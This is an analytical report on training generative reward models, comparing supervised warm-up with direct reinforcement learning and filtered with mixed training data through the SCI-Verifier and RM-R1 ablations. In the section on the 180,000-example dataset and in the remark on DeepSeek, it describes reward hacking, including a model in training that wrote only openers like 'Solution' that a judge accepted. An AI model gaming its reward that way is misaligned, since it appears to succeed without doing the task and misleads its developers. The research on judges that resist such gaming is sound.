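# Training generative reward models: supervised warm-up, direct reinforcement learning, and data quality versus quantity

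## How a generative reward model is trained

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of another model. Developers of large language models rely on reward models in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each one, and becomes more likely to produce the outputs that earned more. A simple rule can assign the reward when a program must pass a set of tests or an arithmetic problem has one right answer. Many tasks have no such rule, so a trained model has to judge the outputs instead. A generative reward model is a language model that judges an output by writing some reasoning (the trace) and then a verdict.

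*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which cost $10 each less a 20 percent discount. The task is to calculate how much he saves. The correct answer is $34, but the solution under review gives $42 because it includes only one of the two bundled services, pricing the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A conventional reward model gave this solution a correctness score of 0.999. The generative model went through the solution line by line, marked the third step as wrong, calculated the correct bundle price, and answered "No" when asked whether the solution was correct. Its score, the average probability of "Yes" over many sampled traces, was 0.0015.

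The conventional model in this comparison outputs only a number. To build one for preferences, developers put a small extra layer on top of a language model, which turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single score $r(x,y)$. They usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, write as

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

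Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so a larger gap in score means a more confident preference. Such a model runs quickly, but it gives no reasons and cannot use more computation on a hard case. A generative model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer, so it can explain its judgments and reason longer about hard cases, but it has to write hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) per judgment. Mahan and colleagues' early versions matched Bradley-Terry models on familiar kinds of prompts and beat them on unfamiliar ones.

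*RRC* (2026) compares the two kinds of reward model after training on the same preference data. It finds that the generative ones are much better at ranking answers, but only marginally better when the probability of the verdict token is used as a numerical reward in RL. Once a model has written out its reasoning, that probability often collapses and no longer indicates how much better one answer is than another.

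### Pairwise, pointwise and reference-based judging

A pairwise judge reads a prompt and two answers and names the better one, while a pointwise judge reads one answer and scores it. In *IRPM* (2026), the pointwise judge first writes a critique of the answer and then produces a score, and the probability of each score depends on the critique as well as the prompt and the answer. According to *RewardAnything* (2025), judging $n$ answers takes about $n$ calls with pointwise scoring and on the order of $n^2$ with pairwise comparison. For 16 answers, that means 16 scores, or 120 comparisons if the judge sees every pair once.

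The third form is verification against a reference. The judge gets the question, a trusted answer and a response, and decides whether the response is correct. The reference makes this much easier. When Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed it from the prompt in *VerifyBench*, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 94.0 to 75.75 percent. Even with the reference, it is hard to decide whether two answers that look different are equivalent. In their error analysis, judges often rejected correct formulas that had not been simplified, or correct lists whose items were in a different order.

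Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, use "verifier" only for models that assess correctness and "reward model" only for models that rank quality. Usage elsewhere is looser, and Zhang and colleagues' verifier works without any reference. The distinction still matters for training because preference labels may record one reader's taste, which makes them harder to trust than correctness labels, which rest on facts. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, and on average two judges picked the same winner only 74 percent of the time.

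### The supervised loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example outputs token by token. For a judge, each example output $y$ is a trace with a verdict at the end, and the input $x$ is everything the judge reads. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the example before token $t$. If the model gives the next token of the example a probability of 0.9, that token adds 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30. Training lowers the total.

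The examples usually come from a stronger model, a practice called distillation. Developers often sample several traces per item and keep those whose verdict matches the label, which is called rejection sampling. This is a weak filter on reasoning, since a judge that guesses between "yes" and "no" will be right half the time. Zhang and colleagues addressed this by giving the model that wrote the traces a correct solution alongside the one under review. They left the correct solution out of the training input so that the verifier would learn to judge without it.

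The sum in the loss also gives every token equal weight. The verdict may be only one token in a 400-token trace, so SFT mostly teaches the model how the teacher writes a judgment. This is useful for a model that has never written one, but a model can imitate the style closely and still judge badly. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites overfitting to patterns in the examples as the reason for following SFT with RL.

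### The reinforcement learning objective

In RL the judge writes its own traces. The developer supplies the items and their labels, and no example reasoning at all. Chen and colleagues train a pairwise judge to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,j)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad R(x,j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

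Here $j$ is the full text of the judgment, $\hat{l}$ is the verdict inside it, and $l$ is the label. The second term is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy, here the model before RL, and $\beta$ sets its strength. $R$ does not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a lucky guess earns as much reward as a careful analysis. A sound judgment also earns less reward when the label is wrong.

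Most of the judges in this literature learn through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), or through a variant of it. For each item the model writes a group of $G$ judgments, or rollouts, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group mean $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s_r$:

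$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r}$$

Every token in the rollout gets this advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, with limits that keep each update small. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good a typical output would be. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

Take four rollouts on one pair of answers, three with the right verdict and one with the wrong one:

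| Rollout | Verdict | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 2 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 4 | wrong | −1 | −1.5 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.5. The squared deviations add up to 3, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.87. Some software divides by three instead, which makes the standard deviation 1 and the advantages 0.5 and −1.5; *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the choices that affect the estimate. Using rewards of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1 would give the same advantages, because the normalization cancels the difference.

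If all four rollouts agree, right or wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about judging from that item. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) With a two-valued reward, GRPO therefore learns only from groups with at least one right and one wrong verdict. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation also raises the advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of 16 where one verdict differs from the rest, that rollout's advantage has a magnitude of 3.87. If the label is wrong and the other 15 judgments are sound, training most strongly reinforces the one bad judgment.

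SFT followed by GRPO is still a common way to train generative reward models. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) uses it for preference and correctness judgments, and *SciGen-Verifier* (2026) uses it for checking scientific images.

### Starting points, and the trouble with "cold start"

The same recipe can start from a base, instruct or reasoning model. A base model has only been pretrained to continue text, so it may not follow a request to compare two answers or finish with a verdict in a set format. An instruct model has been further trained to follow instructions, so a prompt alone is enough for it to judge passably. A reasoning model has also learned to write long reasoning before it answers. Zheng and colleagues trained their final verifiers from two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base. Chen and colleagues used instruct models from the Qwen-2.5 family and, separately, Qwen models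 that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples, largely reasoning traces from its own R1.

A result from one of these starting points may not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues apply RL to the DeepSeek-tuned models without first training them on example judgments, but those models have already had extensive supervised training in how to reason, which a base model lacks.

The phrase "cold start" has two opposite meanings. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's first widely known reasoning model, uses "cold-start data" for the thousands of worked examples on which the company fine-tuned its base model before RL. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses "cold-start approach" for R1-Zero, a sister model that went straight from the base model to RL without those examples. Chen and colleagues follow the second usage, and their "Cold Start RL" is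 RL with no SFT on judgments beforehand. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek collected the examples to ease an unstable "early cold start phase" of RL, so the term for the problem probably came to be used for the examples too.

In this report, "warm-up" means SFT on example judgments before RL, and "direct RL" means RL on judging tasks without a warm-up, whatever the starting model. These definitions apply even where a paper's own wording differs.

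### The two choices

Training a generative reward model involves choosing between a supervised warm-up and direct RL. A warm-up requires traces, usually from a stronger model, and may tie the reward model to that model's habits. Direct RL doesn't need these traces, but the starting model must already get some verdicts right. Otherwise, few groups of sampled verdicts will contain both right and wrong ones, and the model will have little to learn from. Training also involves choosing between a small, carefully filtered dataset and a large one of mixed sources and quality. A large dataset covers more kinds of questions, but it also tends to include more wrong labels and more items that are too easy or too hard to produce both right and wrong verdicts.

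Both choices also affect other models, because the judge's verdicts become their training signal. Yan and colleagues repeatedly trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on math problems, using a different judge for the rewards each time. Judges that had scored well on their benchmark produced clear gains, while weak ones could leave the model worse than before. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of R1's math and coding rewards, citing reward hacking, where the model in training finds outputs that score well without being good. It did use them for general tasks, but limited preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage.

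### Benchmarks that recur

Six benchmarks come up repeatedly in the experiments:

- *RewardBench* (2024) asks for the better of two answers in ordinary chat, in harder chat with trick questions, in safety and in reasoning.
- *RM-Bench* (2024) does the same with answers that differ subtly in content, and varies their style to expose judges that go by presentation.
- RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness, with both pairs and larger sets of answers.
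- JudgeBench, by Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively right and the other contains a subtle error.
- ProcessBench asks for the first wrong step in a written solution to a math problem, or for confirmation that there is none.
- VerifyBench, by Yan and colleagues, tests verification against a reference answer on 2,000 responses, half of them correct. A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, has 1,000 responses on which strong models disagreed. (Li and colleagues published a different benchmark under the same name two months later.)

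Scores on these tests need careful interpretation. Tan and colleagues present every JudgeBench pair in both orders and count inconsistent judgments as wrong, so random guessing would score 25 percent rather than 50. In 2024 they found that many strong models did barely better than guessing. They also generated all 350 pairs with GPT-4o, and warn that the test may be harder for that model than for others. In VerifyBench-Hard, 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a verifier that rejected every response would still score 70.9 percent.

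## SCI-Verifier: 14,000 filtered examples against 180,000 mixed ones

Zheng and colleagues trained SCI-Verifier, a verifier for scientific answers, from base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They concluded that a base model needs a supervised warm-up before RL, and that a large dataset of uneven quality slows RL. Both conclusions rest on ablations, which remove or replace one part of the training recipe and retrain the model. How well the ablations support these conclusions depends on what the full recipe contained.

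### The task and the training data

SCI-Verifier judges only whether a response's final answer is equivalent to the reference answer, so mistakes in the working don't count. One physics question in the data asks for the distance between two spectral lines. The reference answer is 7.16 mm, so a response of 7160 µm is also correct. Other items pair an expanded polynomial with its factored form, or a protein sequence in one-letter codes with the same sequence in three-letter codes.

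Zheng and colleagues collected more than 15,000 questions with answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general knowledge, and had eight language models write over 100,000 responses. They also picked 500 questions per field and had models rewrite each reference answer in five forms meant to be equivalent. Some prompts for this step included examples that were not equivalent. One gave the set {0, 1, 2} as a rewriting of the interval from 0 to 2, which also contains all the numbers in between. Another gave "polar protic solvent" as a form of "ethanol", but the term also describes water. The rewritten answers therefore needed checking as much as the ordinary responses did.

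Five language models did the first round of checking. Four were general-purpose open models, and the fifth was CompassVerifier-32B, a specialized verifier from Liu, Liu and colleagues' *CompassVerifier*. For the test set, SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng's team selected the items on which the models disagreed most and had at least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher label each one. They kept only items on which the people agreed, and gave preference to those where the people contradicted the models. That left 2,500 items, 500 per field. For the training set, they instead discarded items on which the five models disagreed substantially, which left about 14,000. Most of these have labels only from the models.

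Agreement among five models is decent evidence that a label is right, because the other four are unlikely to repeat one model's mistake. It does not catch mistakes that all five share, such as failing to recognize the same unusual form of an answer. The filter also removes many of the hardest items, because the models disagree on them. The 14,000 examples are therefore more accurately labeled than an unfiltered sample, and probably easier too.

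### The two training stages

In the warm-up, larger models wrote traces for the training items. After rejection sampling, Zheng and colleagues kept only the short traces because they had found that long ones lengthened the output without improving accuracy. They then trained the base model on the remaining traces for two passes.

SCI-Verifier's second training stage uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops items during training when they are too easy or too hard. DAPO also loosens the limit on how much an update can raise a token's probability. In SCI-Verifier's settings, an update stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by 28 percent and stops lowering it once it has fallen by 20 percent. The looser upper limit lets rare but useful tokens become more likely with each update.

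The reward has two parts. The first depends on the verdict: 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise, according to the website PaperNotes' summary of the conference version of the paper by Zheng and colleagues. The second is a penalty for length. For a judgment of $|o|$ tokens, it is

$$P = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |o| \le L_{\max} \\ -\lambda\,\dfrac{|o| - L_{\max}}{L_{\text{buffer}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} < |o| \le L_{\max} + L_{\text{buffer}} \end{cases}$$

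A judgment can run to $L_{\max}$ tokens without penalty, then loses reward steadily across a 1,024-token buffer. The training settings do not include the penalty weight $\lambda$. If it were 1, a correct judgment that ended halfway through the buffer would receive a reward of 0.5, no more than the average for a short guess. The preprint sets the penalty beyond the buffer at minus infinity. Taken literally, that would make the group's mean reward infinite and its advantages meaningless. The summary of the conference version gives a fixed penalty of $-\lambda$ instead, which avoids the problem.

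Zheng and colleagues also balanced the labels for RL, so that half the responses were right and half were wrong. A model that always gives the same verdict then gets an average reward of only 0.5, whereas with unbalanced labels it could get more by always giving the more common verdict.

### How well the finished verifier scores

The September 2025 preprint compares the two verifiers with about 15 other models. The table gives accuracy in percent for a few of them. VerifierBench, from the CompassVerifier work, has 2,817 items in math, science, knowledge and general reasoning.

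| Model | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.28 | 93.01 | 90.30 |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 85.40 | 92.37 | 88.90 |
| GPT-5 | 84.92 | 91.80 | 90.40 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.00 | 89.88 | 88.30 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning model) | 74.52 | 85.55 | 84.40 |

SCI-Verifier's 8-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5 a month after OpenAI released it in 2025. That was a strong result at the time, but GPT-5 is no longer the best available model. By August 2026, *AutoVerifier* (2026) was using the later GPT-5.4-Mini for cases its own rules could not settle, and SCI-Verifier was one of its baselines. The score differences between SCI-Verifier and GPT-5 were small. The 8B model led by 1.36 points on SCI-VerifyBench, but with 2,500 items, a gap of almost 2 points could arise by chance if the two models' errors were independent. On VerifyBench-Hard, GPT-5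 led by one answer in a thousand.

The lead over the open models is larger, but SCI-VerifyBench exaggerates it. All five labeling models are also baselines, and the test set favors items on which they disagreed with each other or with people. It therefore overrepresents their likely mistakes, which lowers their scores. CompassVerifier-32B, one of the five, trails SCI-Verifier-8B by 8.3 points on SCI-VerifyBench but only 3.1 on VerifierBench and 2.0 on VerifyBench-Hard.

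The choice of prompt also affects scores. When Zheng and colleagues replaced their own prompt with one adapted from another verifier, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct fell from 88.7 to 75.4 percent on VerifyBench-Hard, while SCI-Verifier-8B lost only 0.6 points. GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, gained almost 8 points on SCI-VerifyBench from the same change. SCI-Verifier-8B's robustness is useful in practice, but a general model's rank depends partly on which prompt it received. The prompt test did not include GPT-5.

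The scores on SCI-VerifyBench changed between versions of the paper. PaperNotes' summary of the version that Zheng and colleagues published at ICLR 2026 gives 92.72 percent for SCI-Verifier-8B and 88.92 percent for GPT-5. The two models still rank in the same order, and their scores on the other two benchmarks are unchanged. The models' average output lengths on SCI-VerifyBench are also unchanged, which suggests that the researchers rescored the same outputs with corrected labels. GPT-5's physics score rose from 74.6 to 89.0 percent. If its verdicts did not change, at least 72 of the 500 physics labels did. That would be a high error rate for labels on which human experts had agreed, and it would raise doubts about the training labels, most of which no person had checked.

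### Training without one of the stages

The first ablation compares four ways of training, at both model sizes. Zheng and colleagues plot the scores as bars, without a table, and describe the order in words:

- SFT on the base model alone gives "relatively strong" performance.
- RL applied directly to the base model performs poorly.
- RL applied to a reasoning model, with no warm-up on judgments, is competitive.
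- SFT on the base model followed by RL is the best of the four, particularly across different test sets.

SCI-Verifier concludes that both stages are indispensable. The evidence supports this for a base model, at least with the paper's data and training budget. But RL also worked when it started from a reasoning model that had never seen an example verification from the paper's dataset. So either a warm-up on judgments or earlier training in general reasoning can prepare a model for RL on judging. The ablation compares models that have had some supervised training in reasoning with models that have had none, so it provides much less evidence about whether an instruct or reasoning model would gain from a warm-up of its own.

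A fifth run that started from the reasoning model and applied SFT on judgments, then RL, would have helped here. *CoSineVerifier* (2025) describes a verifier trained this way, with one pass of SFT and 60 steps of RL on already post-trained Qwen3 models. So some developers consider a warm-up worthwhile even for such models, but their use of one doesn't show that it works better than direct RL.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model did badly because it would need a lot of data to learn the right kind of reasoning without a warm-up, but they do not test this possibility. The standard explanation for why a model would need so much data does not fit a task with two possible verdicts.

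### Why a lucky guess is a problem for a verifier

The standard explanation is that correct rollouts are too rare. Suppose a base model solves a hard math problem once in 100 attempts. In a group of 16 rollouts, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15 percent. The other 85 percent of groups contain only failures, so they give GRPO no training signal. A warm-up raises the success rate, so more groups become useful.

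If a verifier guesses at random between its two verdicts, the chance that all 16 rollouts agree is $2 \times 0.5^{16}$, about 1 in 33,000, so almost every group is mixed. A base model that produces a readable verdict in only one rollout out of five, and guesses when it does, is right 10 percent of the time. About 81 percent of its groups would still contain at least one right verdict and one failure. A shortage of mixed groups is therefore unlikely to be the main reason direct RL failed here, unless the base model almost never finished with a verdict or nearly always gave the same one.

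The trouble lies in what the right verdicts teach. Suppose a sound trace leads to the right verdict 90 percent of the time and a guess does so 50 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the average advantage of sound reasoning is

$$0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$$

On a math problem where guesses almost never succeed, the same sound reasoning would receive nearly 0.9 more reward on average than a guess. The table counts which traces receive a reward in 1,000 rollouts, using invented but plausible success rates. Sound traces are right 90 percent of the time in every row, and guesses are right 50 percent of the time for the verifier and 1 percent for the math problem.

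| Case | Sound traces | Guesses | Sound and right | Guessed and right | Sound share of rewarded traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, no warm-up | 100 | 900 | 90 | 450 | 17% |
| Verifier, after warm-up | 800 | 200 | 720 | 100 | 88% |
| Open-ended math, no warm-up | 100 | 900 | 90 | 9 | 91% |

In the first row, five out of six rewarded traces are lucky guesses. RL still favors sound traces on average, since they earn 0.36 more than the mean reward of 0.54, while guesses earn 0.04 less. But the reward for any single guess is well above or well below the mean, so the model needs many rollouts before the luck averages out. This fits the suggestion that a base model needs a lot of training data, and it also means that a longer run might have narrowed the gap. In the second row, the warm-up has made sound traces common, so they make up most of the rewarded traces.

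The same arithmetic suggests that a base model would learn the output format first. A trace with no readable verdict earns 0 and a guess in the right format earns 0.5 on average, so learning the format gains more reward than the 0.4 available for learning to reason. Much of the early improvement in direct RL may therefore come from learning to give a readable verdict. A reasoning model can already do that, and it starts with a larger share of sound traces, which would explain why RL worked from that starting point without a warm-up. Nobody has confirmed this by counting sound traces in the SCI-Verifier runs. It could be tested by training the base model on a few hundred examples that show the format but contain no useful reasoning, then starting RL. If that closed most of the gap, the main benefit of the warm-up would be teaching the format.

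### The dataset of 180,000 examples

The second ablation swaps the training data. The larger dataset comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and originated in a failed RL run. The researchers were training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge when the model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model had stopped answering the questions and was writing only an opening phrase such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. In later tests on five datasets, the same judge marked ten such empty responses, some of them a single punctuation mark, as correct 66.8 percent of the time on average.

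Zhao and colleagues wanted a verifier that would reject such responses. They started with 160,000 examples that Su and colleagues had released earlier in 2025. Each has a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that had been easy to fool. Zhao and colleagues then added 20,000 examples of their own. They had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from the set, kept only the first sentence of each answer, usually a statement of what the problem requires, and labeled it "no".

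As intended, SFT on the 180,000 examples reduced how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted the empty responses, from an average of 12.6 percent to 0.1 percent. Its accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard rose from 80.2 to 84.4 percent.

However, the examples contain no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues trained their verifiers with SFT alone to output only the verdict. The SCI-Verifier ablation instead used the data to train a verifier by RL.

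### Comparing the two datasets

Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each dataset separately, with SFT alone and with SFT followed by RL. Their own 14,000 examples gave strong results on all three benchmarks under both methods. The 180,000 examples gave reasonable results with SFT, which they attribute to the dataset's size, but were of limited use in RL. They argue that the uneven quality of such a large dataset slows the model's improvement and that filtering is necessary in practice. As in the first ablation, the paper shows the scores only as bars.

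The explanation is reasonable, since wrong labels weaken the signal in RL. If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, sound reasoning that is right 90 percent of the time gets an average reward of $0.9 - 0.8e$, while guessing still gets 0.5. The advantage of sound reasoning therefore falls from 0.4 to $0.4 - 0.8e$, and it disappears when half the labels are wrong.

We can roughly estimate $e$ for the larger dataset from how well Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agrees with human judges. Zhao and colleagues measured this agreement on 500 responses and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. This statistic corrects for chance agreement, and if right and wrong responses are equally common, 0.88 corresponds to agreement on 94 percent of items. With 6 percent of the labels wrong, the advantage of sound reasoning would be 0.35 instead of 0.4. That would slow RL somewhat, but the loss seems too small to account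 for poor results by itself. This estimate of $e$ could be too low if the 160,000 responses were harder to judge than those 500. Wrong labels also tend to cluster on particular kinds of answers, where the model may learn the labeler's mistakes as rules.

Other differences between the datasets could matter as much as the labels. The most serious is that the larger dataset lacks reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues do not explain whether they generated traces for it before the SFT stage or trained on its bare verdicts. In a separate ablation, training without reasoning on the same data substantially reduced performance. If they used bare verdicts here, the model trained on the larger dataset was at that disadvantage before RL began. RL could then have improved it little, because a model that answers in one word has no reasoning to refine. Such a model also tends to repeat the same verdict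 across samples. If it gives the same verdict 99 percent of the time, about 85 percent of its groups of 16 will be unanimous and provide no training signal.

The length of training is also unknown. SCI-Verifier's settings list 20 passes over the data in RL, or about 280,000 item visits for 14,000 examples. The same number would cover the larger dataset less than twice. If both runs had the same number of steps, the model trained on 180,000 examples visited each item far less often, and "slower improvement" might partly reflect that. The 20,000 truncated answers could have slowed improvement further, since a model already trained with SFT will reject nearly all of them and learn nothing more from them in RL.

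The smaller dataset also has an advantage on SCI-VerifyBench because both come from the same pool of questions and responses and contain the same kinds of rewritten answers, although they share no items. This similarity is unlikely to fully explain the smaller dataset's performance, since it also produced good results on the other two benchmarks. VerifyBench-Hard is the more independent of those two, because the verifier that Liu and colleagues developed alongside VerifierBench helped label the 14,000 examples. The written results do not give the size of the gap on each benchmark.

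The experiment therefore shows that one dataset worked better than another in RL for this model and these tests, but it doesn't isolate the effect of filtering or of size. Three more training runs, each on 14,000 examples, would help separate these effects. The first would use a random sample of the larger dataset, to test whether reducing its size hurts performance. The second would use examples from the larger dataset on which the five labeling models agree, to test the filter without changing the source. The third would use a random sample of Zheng's own collection from before the filtering step. If that sample did as well as the filtered set, the filter would have contributed little, and the advantage would come from the questions and the rewritten answers.

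## RM-R1: how much a warm-up adds to an instruction-tuned model

Zheng and colleagues ran their SCI-Verifier ablation on a base model, which leaves open whether a model that already follows instructions needs a warm-up before RL. RM-R1, a family of pairwise judges published at ICLR 2026, allows a fairly direct test. Chen and colleagues gave 7B, 14B and 32B Qwen-2.5 instruct models a warm-up on example judgments and then trained them with RL. They also used RL alone to train the 32B instruct model and reasoning models of all three sizes.

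### The training recipe

The training data consists of about 72,000 pairs of answers, each labeled to show which answer is better. About two-thirds of the pairs involve reasoning, including 10,000 math and 8,000 coding pairs. A quarter come from ordinary chat, and the rest concern safety.

For the warm-up, Chen and colleagues took about 8,700 of these pairs and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a judgment for each. About a quarter of the judgments reached the wrong verdict. For those pairs, they gave OpenAI's o3 the correct verdict and had it write a new trace arguing for it. This keeps hard pairs in the warm-up that rejection sampling would have discarded. However, these traces justify a verdict o3 had been given, so they may be poor examples of how to reach one.

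RM-R1 trained the instruct models on these examples for one pass, then trained them with GRPO on the other 64,000 pairs, using seven rollouts per pair and up to 8,192 tokens per rollout.

The judge is prompted to classify each question as chat or reasoning before judging. For a chat question, which includes anything about safety, it writes a rubric (a list of weighted criteria), justifies it, and compares the answers against it. For a reasoning question, it first solves the problem itself, then compares both answers with its solution, which is a useful reference as long as it is right.

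The best finished judge averaged 81.5 percent across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. GPT-4o averaged 77.7 percent, and the best earlier reward model in the comparison, a conventional one with 70 billion parameters, averaged 78.8 percent. Those baselines date from 2024, so the lead now matters less than the ablations.

### Taking the 32B recipe apart

The main ablation adds one part of the recipe at a time to Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and measures accuracy on RewardBench, in percent:

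| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (instruct model) | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 | |
| Direct RL | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 | 3.7 |
| Direct RL with rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 | 0.6 |
| Direct RL with rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 0.7 |
| Warm-up, then RL with both | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 0.6 |

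The full recipe gains 5.6 points over the instruct model. Direct RL with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 of them, the two changes to the prompt for 1.3, and the warm-up for 0.6. A developer who skipped only the warm-up would get 5.0 of the 5.6 points and need no example judgments.

Nearly all of the warm-up's gain comes from the ordinary chat category, which rises from 92.3 to 95.3. Hard chat gains 0.5 points and safety 0.3, while reasoning falls from 96.3 to 95.2. The untrained instruct model scored 95.8 on ordinary chat, so the warm-up recovers most of what direct RL had lost. Perhaps RL on mostly reasoning pairs makes the judge worse at recognizing a good everyday answer, and the example judgments counteract this, but the ablation doesn't test that explanation.

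Chen and colleagues interpret the same table more favorably to the warm-up. They conclude that RL alone is "insufficient", which is true only in that direct RL finished slightly below the full recipe. They also conclude that distillation improves performance "across all axes", which is wrong for reasoning. They write that direct RL "slightly improves" hard chat and reasoning, but its gains there, 7.2 and 8.1 points, are the two largest changes in the table.

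A difference of 0.6 points is also too small to rely on. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, but the average weights each category equally, and ordinary chat has only 358 pairs. The 3-point gain there amounts to about 11 pairs. If two equally good judges made independent errors, their averages would differ by up to about 1.7 points in 95 percent of comparisons. The judges here scored the same pairs, which narrows that range, but a second training run would add variation. Chen and colleagues report one score per configuration, with no repeated runs or error bars. In another version of the paper, the finished 32B model scores 92.9 on RewardBench instead of 91.4, a discrepancy more than twice the warm-up's contribution.

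Besides the reward for the verdict, the direct RL runs gave a point for the right format. This probably matters little, because a point that all seven rollouts receive cancels out in GRPO. Chen and colleagues also tried a format reward in the full recipe and saw no significant difference.

### The warm-up without RL

The warm-up's share of the gain depends on the order of the accounting. A separate experiment tested the same 32B model straight after the warm-up, before any RL, and it scored 89.0 on RewardBench. Together with the ablation, that gives four combinations:

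| | No RL | RL with rubrics and task sorting |
|---|---|---|
| No warm-up | 85.8 | 90.8 |
| Warm-up | 89.0 | 91.4 |

The warm-up alone adds 3.2 points. RL adds 5.0 points without the warm-up but only 2.4 after it, so the two stages largely substitute for each other on this benchmark. A developer with little computing power might reasonably stop after the warm-up, which takes one pass over 8,700 examples, whereas the RL stage for the 32B model ran on 32 Nvidia H100 chips.

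The same experiment compares SFT on full traces with SFT on the verdict alone, using the same roughly 9,000 examples for both. It also repeats the verdict-only training on the full dataset. All rows start from the 32B instruct model.

| Training | Data | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on verdicts only | 9K | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| SFT on traces (the warm-up) | 9K | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
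| SFT on verdicts only | full | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Warm-up, then SFT on verdicts only | full | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Warm-up, then RL | full | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

On the small dataset, including the traces raises the score by 0.2 points on RewardBench, 1.5 on RM-Bench and 5.1 on RMB. More data does not make up for leaving them out on RMB, where verdict-only training scores slightly lower with the full dataset than with 9,000 examples. Verdict-only training after the warm-up also erases the warm-up's gain on RMB, lowering the score from 72.0 to 65.4, presumably because the model stops writing out its reasoning.

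These results cast doubt on RewardBench as a measure of a warm-up's value. A judge that outputs only a verdict can score 90.9 on it, half a point below the finished RM-R1, but trails RM-R1 by 7.1 points on RMB. The main ablation used RewardBench alone, so it may understate what the warm-up contributes. On RMB, the warm-up alone reaches 72.0, and RL then adds only one point. Testing direct RL on RMB would help show whether the warm-up's example judgments are needed. A score near 66 would mean they provide something RL cannot easily replace, while a score near 72 would mean they are redundant on RMB too.

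### An argument for RL after the warm-up

Chen and colleagues also give a short proof of why SFT needs RL after it. Suppose a judge can use either sound criteria or a shortcut, such as preferring the longer answer. The shortcut gives the wrong verdict on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the SFT examples and a fraction $\delta$ of the cases in RL. Switching to sound criteria reduces the error rate on the SFT examples by $\varepsilon$ and raises the share of correct verdicts in RL by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, RL provides a stronger incentive than SFT to drop the shortcut.

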